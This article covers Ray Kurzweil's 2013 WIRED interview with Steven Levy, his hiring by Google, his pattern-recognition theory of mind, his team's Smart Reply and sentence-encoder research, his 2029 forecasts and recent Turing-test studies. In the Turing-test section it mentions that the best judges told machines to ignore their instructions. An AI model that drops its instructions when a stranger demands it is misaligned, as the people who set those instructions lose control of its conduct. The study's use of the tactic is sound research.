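# Steven Levy's 2013 WIRED interview with Ray Kurzweil on building AI at Google

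## The hiring of Ray Kurzweil and Levy's interview

On 25 April 2013 the technology magazine WIRED published Steven Levy's interview with Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who had joined Google a few months earlier. Levy was a journalist who had written a book about the company. Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive, had recruited Kurzweil to work on natural language understanding, the ability of computers to go beyond matching words and work with the meaning of ordinary speech or writing. Levy and Kurzweil discussed the future of Google's search engine, Kurzweil's prediction that computers would understand human emotion by 2029, and the possibility of a conscious machine.

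Four terms often come up in discussions of Kurzweil. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. A machine passes the Turing test if judges cannot tell it from a person in written conversation. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, so that they learn their own features from data. Kurzweil uses "the singularity" to mean the merging of human and machine intelligence, which he dates to about 2045. By then, he told Wolfe (2014) in *Weekend Confidential*, a Wall Street Journal profile, brain extensions will have raised human intelligence a billionfold. Journalists often use the word more darkly. Ashlee Vance, writing in Bloomberg Businessweek, used it for the moment when superintelligent machines come to something like life and either destroy humanity or carry it to great heights.

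### Levy and Kurzweil

Levy had followed Google almost from its beginning. In a talk that the Carnegie Council published as *In the Plex* (2011), he recalled trying the search engine in 1998, the year the company was founded, and writing about it for Newsweek. He first visited the headquarters in October 1999, close to Halloween. Page, dressed as a Viking, and his co-founder, Sergey Brin, dressed as a cow, explained how the search engine worked. In 2007 Levy spent 16 days travelling round the world with a group of the company's future managers. The trip gave him the idea of writing about Google from the inside, and the company let him sit in on its meetings for more than two years. The resulting book, also called *In the Plex*, came out in 2011, by which time he was a senior writer at WIRED.

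Kurzweil, born in 1948, made his name with machines that read. Judge writes in *AI Legend Ray Kurzweil Starts Today As Google Director Of Engineering* that he developed the first software that could recognise printed characters in any font in 1974. The Kurzweil Reading Machine, which read printed pages aloud to blind people, followed in 1976. He sold music synthesisers from 1984 and then worked on speech recognition, a much harder problem than turning text into speech. The CSQ magazine profile *Ray Kurzweil* and several reports of his hiring also credit him with the first text-to-speech synthesiser, which is generous because Bell Labs and other institutions did much of the development.

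By 2012 the public knew Kurzweil at least as well for his forecasts as for his inventions. He had written several books on the exponential growth of computing and on AI that would surpass human intelligence, and others on how to live long enough to escape death. He kept a storage locker of family photographs, letters and utility bills. Vance reported that Kurzweil hoped a computer would one day use them to reconstruct his dead father.

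Kurzweil's newest book, *How to Create a Mind*, appeared in November 2012 and led to his hiring by Google. It set out what he calls the pattern recognition theory of mind, which he summarised in a Fortune interview, *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013). According to the theory, the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain, runs a single algorithm throughout. It consists of about 300 million modules of roughly 100 neurons each, arranged in a hierarchy, and each module learns to recognise a pattern.

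### How Google hired him

Kurzweil met Page in July 2012 to talk about the book, which Page had read in draft. According to *Deep learning* (2013), an article published two days before Levy's interview, Kurzweil wanted to start a company, not take a job. He hoped to build a truly intelligent computer that could understand language and then draw inferences and make decisions on its own. This would require data and computing power on a scale that Google had but a new company would lack. Page offered to try to give him some access, but warned that "it's going to be very difficult to do that for an independent company". He suggested that Kurzweil join Google instead. Kurzweil, who had only held jobs at his own companies, quickly agreed.

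Other accounts differ in the details. In CSQ's version, Kurzweil asked Page to invest in the ideas, and Page answered, "Why don't you do it here at Google?" Kurzweil gave a fuller account to Carole Cadwalladr of the Guardian, which insideHPC's *Kurzweil* (2014) summarised. In that account, the offer grew out of long-running conversations about AI, and the two had already collaborated on special projects over several years. Page promised him the independence he had enjoyed at his own company and "Google-scale resources".

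Vance reported that before hiring Kurzweil, Page had also given more than $250,000 of his own money to help start Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded. The university ran ten-week programmes on AI, robotics and biotechnology a couple of miles from Google's campus.

Kurzweil announced his hiring in his online newsletter on Friday 14 December 2012. He reminded readers that in 1999 he had predicted self-driving cars and phones that could answer questions within about a decade, and that people had called the predictions unrealistic. Google had since demonstrated the cars, and people were asking their Android phones questions. *Famed futurist to direct engineering at Google* (AFP, 2012) quotes his statement that he and the company would now "turn the next decade's 'unrealistic' visions into reality."

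The announcement gave Monday 17 December as Kurzweil's first day, and Judge reported his arrival that morning. *Deep learning* and CSQ put the start in January 2013. The dates would be consistent if he formally started before Christmas and began the work after the holidays.

Kurzweil's one-sentence job description was to bring natural language understanding to Google. When the hire was announced, Engadget's *Ray Kurzweil becomes a Googler, named Director of Engineering* mentioned projects in machine learning and language processing but added that no specifics had surfaced. Kurzweil gave more detail in an email to the trade magazine Speech Technology, printed in *Speech Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Google*. He would try to get computers to understand the semantic content of language, meaning what a text says as distinct from the words it uses, and apply that understanding to search and question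 answering.

Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, commented for the company. He praised Kurzweil's work on character recognition, speech recognition and machine learning, and mentioned the reading machine, which the musician Stevie Wonder used. He also welcomed Kurzweil's "ambitious, long-term thinking" and expected his approach to problem-solving to be "incredibly valuable" to projects already under way. Norvig did not discuss the singularity or any of Kurzweil's predicted dates.

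### What Kurzweil told Levy

This account of the interview relies on other outlets' reports rather than WIRED's own text. *Google is working on a search system that can understand your emotions* (2013), published the same day, has the fullest quotation on search. Kurzweil told Levy that search had moved beyond finding keywords but still did not read the billions of pages on the web and in books for their semantic content. He said that someone who writes a blog post has "got something to say", and he wanted computers to pick up on it. He thought this was feasible and that, if it worked, people could ask a search engine more complex questions.

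BGR, a technology news site, reported the same aim and added that Kurzweil eventually wanted search to handle language that involves emotional intelligence, which he described as "being funny, getting the joke, being sexy, being loving, understanding human emotion." He expected computers to have a deep understanding of human emotion by 2029. He also predicted that at about the same time, tiny robots in the body would supply nutrients and remove excess fat, so that people could eat as much junk food as they liked.

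In BGR's summary, the work at Google concerned the meaning of text and better answers to complicated questions, and emotion came later. The headlines combined these two aims. A reader who saw only that Google "is working on" a system that understands emotions would have taken a forecast for 2029 as a description of current engineering. Coverage of the interview also discussed "hard AI", the view that an artificial being can be conscious. That is a larger claim than the one about emotion, because a program might recognise or make a joke without experiencing anything.

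### The same ideas in other interviews

Little of this was new to people who had followed Kurzweil that winter. In January he described his project to the website Singularity Hub as "ambitious". TechRadar's *Google, Ray Kurzweil developing 'ambitious' intelligent A.I. search tech* highlighted the idea of a search engine that answers questions before anyone asks them. Kurzweil had forecast this before he joined Google. According to Speech Technology, he said in a 2008 keynote to a speech-technology conference that search engines would be like little assistants, offering information when they detected a user struggling.

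Kurzweil had also made the point about blog posts before his interview with Levy. Asked what he was doing at Google, he replied in *Q&A* (2013), dated 23 January, that the writer of an article or a blog post is not just producing "a bag of words" but creating semantic meaning. "Bag of words" is a technical term for representing a text by the words it contains, regardless of their order. He also spoke of the billions of web and book pages that a computer might read and, at least on some level, understand. He wanted the system to get to know its user, including the user's own concerns and the kind of information they were looking for, which the reports of what he told Levy do not mention.

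The remarks on emotion follow the same pattern. When O'Keefe asked in January how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain, Kurzweil said that he had "consistently said 2029". He argued that if logical thinking were the essence of intelligence, computers would already be ahead. He said people were still better at being funny, being sexy and expressing love convincingly, which he called the cutting edges of human intelligence. In early May, about a week after Levy's interview, he gave nearly the same list in Marketplace's *Google's Ray Kurzweil on the computers that will live in our brains* (2013), but spoke of human levels of understanding "by the 2030s", a little looser than 2029.

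In the interview with Levy, Kurzweil applied positions he had already worked out to his new employer rather than disclosing a new plan, often in phrases he had used before. Because he gave other interviewers the same arguments in almost the same words, the second-hand reports of what he told Levy are easier to trust, at least on search and on emotion.

### How the press received the hiring

The speech industry welcomed the hire, and the business press mostly did too. Dan Miller, an analyst at Opus Research, told Speech Technology that Google had gained someone "steeped in speech automation" and was one of very few companies that could build a strong rival to Siri, Apple's voice assistant. In *Google's Ray Kurzweil hire could yield some good returns*, Dignan (2012) wrote that Kurzweil's knowledge of machine learning could affect Google's networks, data centres and algorithms as well as its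 showier projects. In *Genius Inventor Kurzweil Gets Keys to Google Playground*, Morphy (2012) called him a "twofer", a brilliant engineer with name recognition. Vance grouped him with Google's earlier celebrity hires, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and the economist Hal Varian.

Some of the excitement came from people misreading his job title. Vance and *Deep learning* both described him as "a" director of engineering, which is a senior post but not the top one. Motherboard's *Did Google Hire Ray Kurzweil to Produce Skynet?* said he led the company's whole engineering department, and concluded that Google must therefore believe the singularity was coming. The article was partly a joke, and Skynet is the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The writer admitted to guessing when suggesting that Google and Kurzweil had discussed building a self-aware machine.

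Critics mocked Kurzweil as a futurist but seldom as an inventor. A column that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted on its website called him a genius whose inventions had helped make some of Google's feats possible. But it dismissed him as an author, calling him "a sci-fi Deepak Chopra", after the bestselling spiritual writer, and saying that his fantasies about immortality and consciousness drove scientists "batty". The entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made a similar distinction about Singularity University, telling Vance that he found both very interesting work on technology and "very silly woolgathering" there. Looking back in a Guardian passage that beSpacific reproduced, Cadwalladr wrote that people in technology knew Kurzweil as either a "brilliant maverick" or a "narcissistic crackpot".

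Giovanni Tiso made a more pointed criticism in Overland's *Google wants to live forever*, taking a Wall Street Journal interview as a sign that Google had hired Kurzweil to pursue immortality. He added a rumour from a ZDNet blog post that the promise of indefinite life might help Google recruit the best software engineers. Kurzweil's own remarks in the Journal suggest that Google hired him for other work. According to the digest in The Week's *The forever man*, he said that if he fell seriously ill with something like cancer, he would put his other projects aside and develop a cure. Asked why he did not start at once, he replied that he had to pick his priorities, and that he had joined Google.

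## What Kurzweil meant by understanding language, and what his team built

About a year into the job, Kurzweil described the search engine he was trying to build. He told Rosenbush (2014), in *Google's Ray Kurzweil Envisions New Era of Search*, that people could ask it paragraph-long questions, and that it might ask questions back to find out what they needed. They could also assign it a research project, and it would keep scanning for relevant material. He expected noticeable advances within five to eight years and human-like search by 2029.

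### One query, two kinds of search

Kurzweil's best example of understanding comes from his 2014 Guardian interview, which Search Engine Land's *Ray Kurzweil's Job At Google* quotes at length. If a computer reads that John sold his red Volvo to Mary, understanding the sentence includes inferring that Mary now owns the car.

Suppose someone asks a search engine, "Who owns the red Volvo?" An engine that only matches keywords looks for pages with the words "owns", "red" and "Volvo". The page about the sale has only two of these words, so it ranks below an older, outdated page that says "John owns a red Volvo". A system that worked with semantic content would connect selling with a change of owner and answer "Mary", even though no page states that Mary owns the car.

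Google's search engine was already better than this caricature. A user could ask how old Barack Obama was, follow up with "How tall is he?", and get Obama's height. But according to MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us*, search engines and virtual assistants still often ignored word order and relied on matching and counting keywords. Apple's Siri tried to fit each request into one of a few categories, which triggered scripted responses.

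Kurzweil compared his project with Watson, the IBM computer that beat two former champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson had read hundreds of millions of pages, but he thought it read each one poorly. *How to Make a Mind* (Kurzweil, 2013), an article drawn from his book, gives the example of naming the five main themes of *A Tale of Two Cities*. A modified Watson could find documents in which critics discuss the themes, but it could not work them out from the novel alone. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, was harsher, telling MIT Technology Review that Watson was "cute as a demonstration" but would not transfer to other situations.

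In the Guardian interview Kurzweil complained that Watson was "doing a sort of pattern matching", which is an odd complaint from someone who thinks the human mind works by recognising patterns. In the book he had defended Watson against the philosopher John Searle, who argued that it manipulated symbols without grasping their meaning. Kurzweil replied that the brain, too, performs a hierarchy of statistical analyses. The two positions are consistent only if Watson's fault was that its patterns were too shallow. It could match the words of a sentence about a sale but had no pattern for what happens in a sale.

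### The design he had in mind

The pattern recognition theory of mind explains how deeper patterns might arise. In reading, low-level recognisers in the neocortex respond to the strokes of a letter. Their output feeds recognisers for whole letters, which feed recognisers for words. Signals also travel downwards, so if a smudge hides one letter of a familiar word, the word recogniser primes the letter recognisers for the missing letter. Kurzweil held that the same arrangement continues up to abstract ideas. He based this partly on introspection. People can recite the alphabet easily but struggle to say it backwards, which suggested to him that the brain stores memories as ordered sequences.

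He wanted to build a digital version. In *How to Make a Mind* he argued that a hierarchy of this kind can learn only one or two levels at a time. He would therefore start with networks already trained to recognise speech, printed characters and the structures of language. The system would then read the same documents repeatedly, learning a new conceptual level each time, much as people understand a difficult book better on a second reading. A separate module would scan its ideas for contradictions and look for a higher-level idea that resolved them.

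In the book, Kurzweil was unimpressed by neural networks and favoured building the system with methods from his speech recognition work. One was the hidden Markov model, which infers a hidden sequence, such as the words someone spoke, from an observable one, such as sound. He planned to stack these models in a hierarchy and tune them with genetic algorithms, which generate many variants of a design and breed new ones from the best.

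*Deep learning* reports that Kurzweil said he had in mind a graph-based way of representing what language means for his work at Google. In the graph, John, Mary and the Volvo would be points, and "owns" would be a link that moves when the car's owner changes. He also planned to use the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of things and the relations between them, which by his account covered 700 million concepts. This suited his view that a robust system should combine self-organising learning with carefully codified facts. His model for the codified part was Wolfram|Alpha, which computes answers from data that its staff have checked. Its creator, Stephen Wolfram, estimated that it answered about 90% of questions correctly, against about 80% for self-organising methods such as Watson's. Kurzweil cautioned that users had learned which questions to ask each system.

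The other resource was Google's deep learning systems, one of which had learned to detect cats from 10 million frames of internet video. Marcus (2015), in *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, thought this was far from understanding what a cat is, although he saw no reason in principle why silicon could not think.

### The critics of the theory

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, had already reviewed Kurzweil's book for The New Yorker under the title *Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind*. He argued that little in the theory was new except the name. He wrote that it resembled the neocognitron, a layered model of vision from 1980, and was even closer to the hierarchical temporal memory that the inventor Jeff Hawkins had been promoting. Marcus also wanted a working computer model as proof, and noted that programmers had built many similar machines, often with poor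 results. He expanded on the argument in *Gary Marcus on AI*, a podcast with Danaylov (2012).

Other reviewers attacked the theory's scope. The computer scientist Simson Garfinkel doubted that it could be tested and expected the brain to use many algorithms, not one. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in The New York Review of Books that pattern recognition belongs to perception and leaves out imagining, intending and feeling pain. *Delusions of a "besotted technophile"*, a review in Prospect, said that Kurzweil had barely engaged with fifty years of philosophy of mind. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, a neuroscientist argued more narrowly that Kurzweil had confused analogues with homologues. The wings of birds and insects are analogues because they do the same job but evolved separately. Brains and computers may both recognise patterns, the neuroscientist wrote, "but they do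 it differently".

Kurzweil told O'Keefe that his single algorithm ran counter to the spirit of much of neuroscience, which assigns different algorithms to different regions of the brain. In Scientific American's *On TV, Ray Kurzweil Tells Me How to Build a Brain*, he also spoke of using the theory more modestly, as a "biologically inspired paradigm" for better AI. A design can be useful even if it gets the brain wrong, so this partly answers Garfinkel and McGinn, but not Marcus, who had asked for a machine that worked.

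### Smart Reply

The team's most widely used published work was on Smart Reply, an email feature that suggests short responses, typically three, which a user can send with a tap. Kurzweil did not co-author the first paper on it. That paper, *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016), reported that the original system already assisted with 10% of mobile replies in Inbox, Google's alternative email app. The system used long short-term memory networks, neural networks that process text one word at a time while carrying information forward. They worked well but needed a great deal of computing.

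*Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017), which Kurzweil co-wrote, describes a simpler system that replaced them. It picks replies from a fixed set that Google selected from millions of common messages. The system splits an email into n-grams, which are single words or short runs of words. It looks up a list of 320 numbers for each n-gram, adds the lists together and passes the total through a neural network, which produces a vector of 500 numbers. A parallel network has already turned every possible reply into a vector of the same length. To score a reply, the system takes the dot product of the two vectors, multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results.

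A toy version needs only two numbers per vector. Suppose the network turns a message from the paper, "Did you manage to print the document?", into (2, 1). This vector and the reply vectors below are invented. Each reply's probability is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these values for all the replies, which here is 27.8.

| Candidate reply | Vector | Score | *e* to the score | Probability |
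|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's printed. | (1, 1) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 | 20.1 | 72% |
| Yes, I did. | (1, 0) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 | 7.4 | 27% |
| See you on Friday. | (−1, 1) | 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1 | 0.4 | 1% |

The probabilities matter in training. For each email, the network is given the reply the person sent and, as wrong answers, the replies to other emails in the same batch. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reply. In the example, the penalty is about 0.33 if the person wrote "It's printed." and about 4.3 if they wrote "See you on Friday.", in which case training adjusts the vectors to make that reply more likely. Once the system is running, it can skip the probabilities, because the reply with the highest score always has the highest probability.

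As a side effect, this method favoured long, specific replies over short, general ones, because common replies often appeared as wrong answers in training, which lowered their scores. Henderson and colleagues corrected for this by adding a bonus for replies that are common in ordinary language, equal to the logarithm of a reply's frequency multiplied by a constant. If the constant is 0.5 and "Yes, I did." is 100 times as common as either of the other replies, its entry in the fourth column grows tenfold relative to theirs, from 7.4 to 74. Its probability rises to 78%, overtaking "It's printed.", which falls to 21%. The real system's suggestions for this message changed in the same direction.

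The team trained and tested the models on about 300 million pairs of emails and replies. In the main offline test, a model had to pick the true reply out of 100 candidates, so guessing would succeed 1% of the time. The best dot-product model succeeded 52% of the time. When both types of model trained on batches of 25, a slower model that examined each email and reply together scored 49%, and the dot-product model scored 48%. But the dot-product model could handle larger batches, and it did better with them because they gave it more wrong answers to learn from.

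Live tests measured how often users clicked a suggestion. An early version had 67% of the original system's click rate. The bonus for common replies raised this to 88%, and better data sampling and a new network structure raised it to 104%. The final system took 1% of the original's response time. Strope and Kurzweil (2017) announced the new version that May in *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*. At the time, Smart Reply accounted for about 12% of mobile replies in Inbox.

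### How much of the brain was in it

Henderson and colleagues explicitly linked their design to Kurzweil's theory of the neocortex. Smart Reply uses a hierarchy of similar modules, as the neocortex does in his theory. At the lower level, separate networks score a reply against the body of the email and against its subject line. The upper level combines their results.

But Smart Reply's hierarchy has only two levels, and much of the theory is missing. Information flows only upwards when the system runs, so it has no equivalent of the word recogniser that helps to fill in a smudged letter. The levels train together, not one after another. The system uses the neural networks that Kurzweil had doubted instead of hidden Markov models. Vector quantisation, another technique the book favours, helped to speed up the search for replies by approximating vectors by their nearest entries in a stored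 list. The letter-writer's distinction fits Smart Reply well, which is at most an analogue of the neocortex.

The results also give little evidence of whether the hierarchy helped. The team introduced the two-level structure in the same step as the better data sampling, so the live tests don't show how much each contributed to the rise from 88% to 104%. Nautilus' *Last Words Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* gives a separate reason for doubt, reporting that the early gains from deep learning in language processing had not come mainly from hierarchy.

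A larger change was in the treatment of meaning. Kurzweil had told the Guardian that his team would "actually encode" facts such as the transfer of ownership in a sale. Henderson and colleagues argued against hand-designed representations of meaning because they are brittle and work only in situations the designer imagined. Their network formed its own vectors instead of using the graph of meaning. As a practical standard, they proposed that a system "shows evidence of understanding when it offers useful responses".

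Smart Reply also doesn't represent a sentence's full structure. Kurzweil told Las Vegas Weekly that a text is more than "a bag of words", but the system represents an email as what the paper calls a bag of n-grams. These short runs of words preserve some of the word order. When the team trained a second network to reconstruct sentences from the summed n-gram representations alone, its uncertainty about each next word was only slightly greater than if it were choosing among 1.2 equally likely words, out of a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands.

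Strope and Kurzweil reported that the system could find apt replies that shared no keywords, or even synonyms of keywords, with the email. That goes beyond keyword matching, although they gave examples, not a count. But usefulness is a lenient test of understanding. When someone asks whether you printed the document, Smart Reply has no information about whether you did. If two of its suggestions mean yes, it makes sure the third means no, and you choose.

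### The sentence encoder

The team's next system was closer to what a search engine needs. In *Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018), Cer, Yang and colleagues, again including Kurzweil, released models that turn any English sentence into a vector of 512 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. For example, two vectors 60 degrees apart have a similarity of 1 − 60/180, or about 0.67.

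Cer and colleagues built two versions. The simpler one averages the vectors of the words and word pairs in a sentence and passes the result through a neural network. The other is a transformer, a kind of network that Vaswani and colleagues had introduced the year before. It computes a representation of each word that takes into account all the other words and their order. The transformer was usually more accurate, but its computing time grew with the square of the sentence's length, while the averaging version's grew in direct proportion to length.

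On a standard test of sentence similarity, the transformer's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human judgements, compared with 0.72 for the averaging version. The vectors were most useful to people with little data of their own. In telling positive film reviews from negative ones, a classifier that used the transformer's vectors reached about 85% accuracy after only 1,000 examples. Classifiers trained from scratch reached 67 to 68% on the same examples, and the better of them needed all 67,000 to match the transformer-based classifier. But in sorting questions by type, a network trained from scratch reached 96%, while a classifier using only the transformer's vectors reached 93%.

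Other developers also used the encoder. *If I Hear You Correctly* (2020) tested it in chatbots that conduct interviews and found that it performed about as well as BERT, a larger Google transformer. BERT's smallest encoding took twice as much space to store.

In the Volvo example, the encoder could plausibly match a question about who bought a car with a sentence about selling one, which a keyword engine might miss. But it represents each sentence as a point in space, and comparing two points gives only a single number for how similar the sentences are. Another program would have to read the sentence and infer that Mary is the new owner. By 2018 Kurzweil's team had published good components for a search engine that handles meaning, but not the system he had described for reading text.

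### What produced today's language abilities

The reader came from large language models. Most are transformers, like the more accurate of the two sentence encoders, but they learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and can then produce text of their own. Smart Reply could only choose from a list, and the sentence encoder could only return a vector. As of 2026, language models can identify who owns the Volvo and explain why. They can also answer questions a paragraph long, ask for clarification, discuss the themes of a novel they have just been given and carry out research on the web, though they still sometimes state falsehoods as fact.

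Kurzweil correctly expected machines to learn by reading most of the web and to build layers of increasingly abstract patterns without people writing the rules. A transformer also repeats one basic design from layer to layer, which loosely recalls his claim that the neocortex runs a single algorithm throughout. But Marcus had pointed out that layered pattern recognisers were an old idea. The more distinctive parts of Kurzweil's plan played little part in the breakthrough, since language models do not need a hand-designed graph of meaning and their layers learn together.

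Kurzweil predicted the timing better than the technical approach. The five to eight years he gave in the interview with Rosenbush meant 2019 to 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought large language models to the general public, in November 2022.

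## The forecast of human-level and conscious machines by 2029

Kurzweil had been forecasting human-level machines by 2029 long before he joined Google. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he recalled predicting in 1999 that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test and do anything a human can do. He said Stanford held a conference on the prediction, and the experts who attended agreed it would happen but on average expected it to take a hundred years. In 2024 he still stood by 2029, though he thought the machines would probably arrive sooner, and he still predicted the singularity for 2045.

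### Four different claims

BGR reported 2029 as Kurzweil's forecast for when machines would understand emotion. Others discussing Kurzweil give the same date for passing the Turing test, for human-level intelligence and sometimes for consciousness. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A Turing test is an experiment whose value as evidence depends on how good the judges are and how long they talk to the machine. Matching human ability is a much broader achievement, because a machine would have to perform as well as people across most kinds of intellectual work, including jobs that take days and are too long for a chat. To understand emotion in the sense Kurzweil gave Levy, a machine would have to get a joke or notice that someone is upset, and respond well. Researchers could compare it with people on such tasks, but there is no agreed test for whether it is conscious,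 meaning whether it feels anything.

A system can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, it might prove a theorem but be recognizable as a machine in casual conversation, or convince a judge that it is human for five minutes but be unable to do a day's work.

### The argument from computing power

Kurzweil explained his reasoning at length in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009). He began with his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next. By his figures, the computing power that a dollar buys was doubling every three years in 1900, every two years in 1950, every year in 2000 and every 11 months by 2009.

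He then estimated how much computing a brain does. It has about 100 trillion connections, each performing about 200 calculations a second, or 2 × 10¹⁶ in total. He used the round figure of 10¹⁶ calculations a second for a simulation of the whole brain and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by 2019. The software would come from brain research. The resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, and scientists had already modelled about 20 regions. By 2029, he argued, they would know the brain's methods well enough to recreate them, and the hardware would be more than powerful enough.

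The forecast is very sensitive to the doubling time, because computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 2 raised to the number of doublings in the 16 years from Levy's interview to 2029.

| Doubling time | Doublings, 2013 to 2029 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 17.5 | about 180,000 times |
| 1 year | 16 | 65,536 times |
| 18 months | 10.7 | about 1,600 times |
| 2 years | 8 | 256 times |

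In 2009 Kurzweil called the curve "doubly exponential", meaning that the doubling time keeps shrinking, but in 2024 he told Science Friday that it was "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", meaning that the doubling time stays the same. His 2024 figures were 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 and 135 billion for the latest machine, an increase of about 19 quadrillionfold, although he put it at 75 quadrillion. Either increase implies a doubling roughly every 18 months, so the third row of the table fits his long-run data best.

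Kurzweil's milestone for 2019 also looks too early. At 135 billion calculations a second per dollar, $1,000 buys 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, about 1/74 of the brain estimate. In 2024 he gave a lower threshold for human-level performance, about a trillion calculations a second. If he meant a trillion per dollar, the unit on his graph, just under three more doublings would be enough. At 18 months each, they would take a little over four years, until 2028 or 2029.

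These errors weaken the forecast less than they may seem to. Doubling every 18 months instead of every year leaves computing 40 times more expensive by 2029, but a company can make up the difference by spending 40 times as much. The premise that computing would get exponentially cheaper has held up well enough, though, as Kurzweil himself stressed, it doesn't determine what software to run.

### The argument from brain science

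Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, thought software would delay human-level machines. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes the argument he made with Mark Greaves for a "complexity brake". They argued that the more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, so each step in understanding it is harder than the last. Understanding would therefore not advance as quickly as computers and brain scans improve.

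A passage in Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year* supports Allen. It argues that data about the brain grow exponentially while understanding grows slower than linearly. Basic questions about cortical circuits that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel raised in 1962 were still open 50 years later. The passage also says that brains contain hundreds of distinct types of nerve cell and are "not assembled out of billions of identical LEGO blocks". This counts against Kurzweil's picture of the neocortex as one module repeated hundreds of millions of times.

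Kurzweil had already answered an objection about the brain's complexity in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He argued that the genome holds relatively little information, so the brain's design must be far simpler than the finished brain. This limits how much scientists have to discover, but even a short set of instructions can take a very long time to decipher.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks down Allen's argument against a singularity by 2045. Allen considered three ways to get the necessary software: understanding the brain scientifically, copying a brain in detail, or building something equivalent from scratch. He thought none would succeed by then, the last because AI research was far from the goal and was not improving exponentially. AI Impacts commented that he gave too little evidence to establish how fast brain science or AI research was moving.

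Researchers built large language models from scratch, without a working theory of the cortex. Allen may well have been right about brain science, but he was wrong to expect so little from AI research. As with search, Kurzweil's date has held up better than his account of how machines would reach human-level intelligence.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was ruder than Allen. He compared Kurzweil's futurist thinking to "dog excrement", according to the column that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted. The insult is not an argument against the forecasts. In a 2023 podcast interview, after ChatGPT's release, Hofstadter said that progress in AI had surprised him and that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He now expected AI to eclipse human beings soon. His timeline had moved much closer to Kurzweil's, but he described the prospect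 with terror, while Kurzweil looks forward to it.

### Turing tests since 2025

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 games with undergraduates and paid online participants. In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then picked which one was the person, with a 50% chance of being right by guessing.

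Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56%. The researchers had told both models to play a shy 19-year-old who liked internet culture, wrote very short messages and left out full stops. When told only to convince the judge that they were human, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and LLaMa 38%. As a check on the judges, the experiment included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. It won 23%, so the judges were not just guessing.

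The five-minute games were short, with a median of only eight messages. Judges also tended to ask about daily life and opinions, and only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. The judges who did best said something bizarre or told the machine to ignore its instructions, but few tried this.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave judges more time. They tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish in May 2026, expecting it to fail because its training data contained much less Finnish than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs sharply from the written language. They had the model write its own instructions for passing as a Finn, so that any success could not be attributed to a researcher's clever prompt. The software also included an instruction to match the length of the human's answers, which may have helped the model.

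Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine and 3 were too unsure to count either way. Many took slang as a sign of a human writer. In the 23 rounds where judges mentioned colloquial language, they were right twice and wrong 15 times. Judges who looked for the known weaknesses of language models did better than chance.

The Finnish result is weaker than the American one because the sample is so small. Even if such judges could spot the human about two-thirds of the time, a group of 36 might score this low by chance. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges completed only about five rounds on average. Each participant was also answering someone else's questions, so an hour of play was much less demanding than an hour of continuous questioning.

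### The bet with Kapor

Kurzweil has long argued that easy versions of the Turing test prove little. In 2009 he criticised the Loebner competition, an annual Turing test, for treating a machine that fooled 30% of judges as a success. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he refused to accept Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that had passed a different version of the test, and posted a transcript to show the chatbot's faults. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed.

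In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the entrepreneur who later complained about "woolgathering" at Singularity University, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass a harder version of the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message for two hours per candidate, for a total of 24 hours per trial. A session has at least three trials. The candidates may invent life stories, but the people must not get help from AI.

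To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the people. For example, if the judges rank the computer 3, 2 and 3, its median is 3, and it meets the ranking requirement if at least two of the people have medians of 3 or lower.

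Neither experiment came close to these conditions. The bet gives each judge two hours with a single candidate, while Jones and Bergen gave their judges five minutes for two. A committee that includes Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they nominate, chooses the judges, so Kapor has a good opportunity to get sceptical ones. A model that wins with short, vague replies for five minutes might contradict itself or fail to sustain a personality over two hours.

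Users of Metaculus, a prediction website, still favour Kurzweil's side of the bet. Barnett (2020) asked them about it, and by October 2025 they gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the Turing test before 2030. On a related question about a long test with well-informed, adversarial judges, their median date for the first pass was 10 May 2029.

### Emotion and human-level ability

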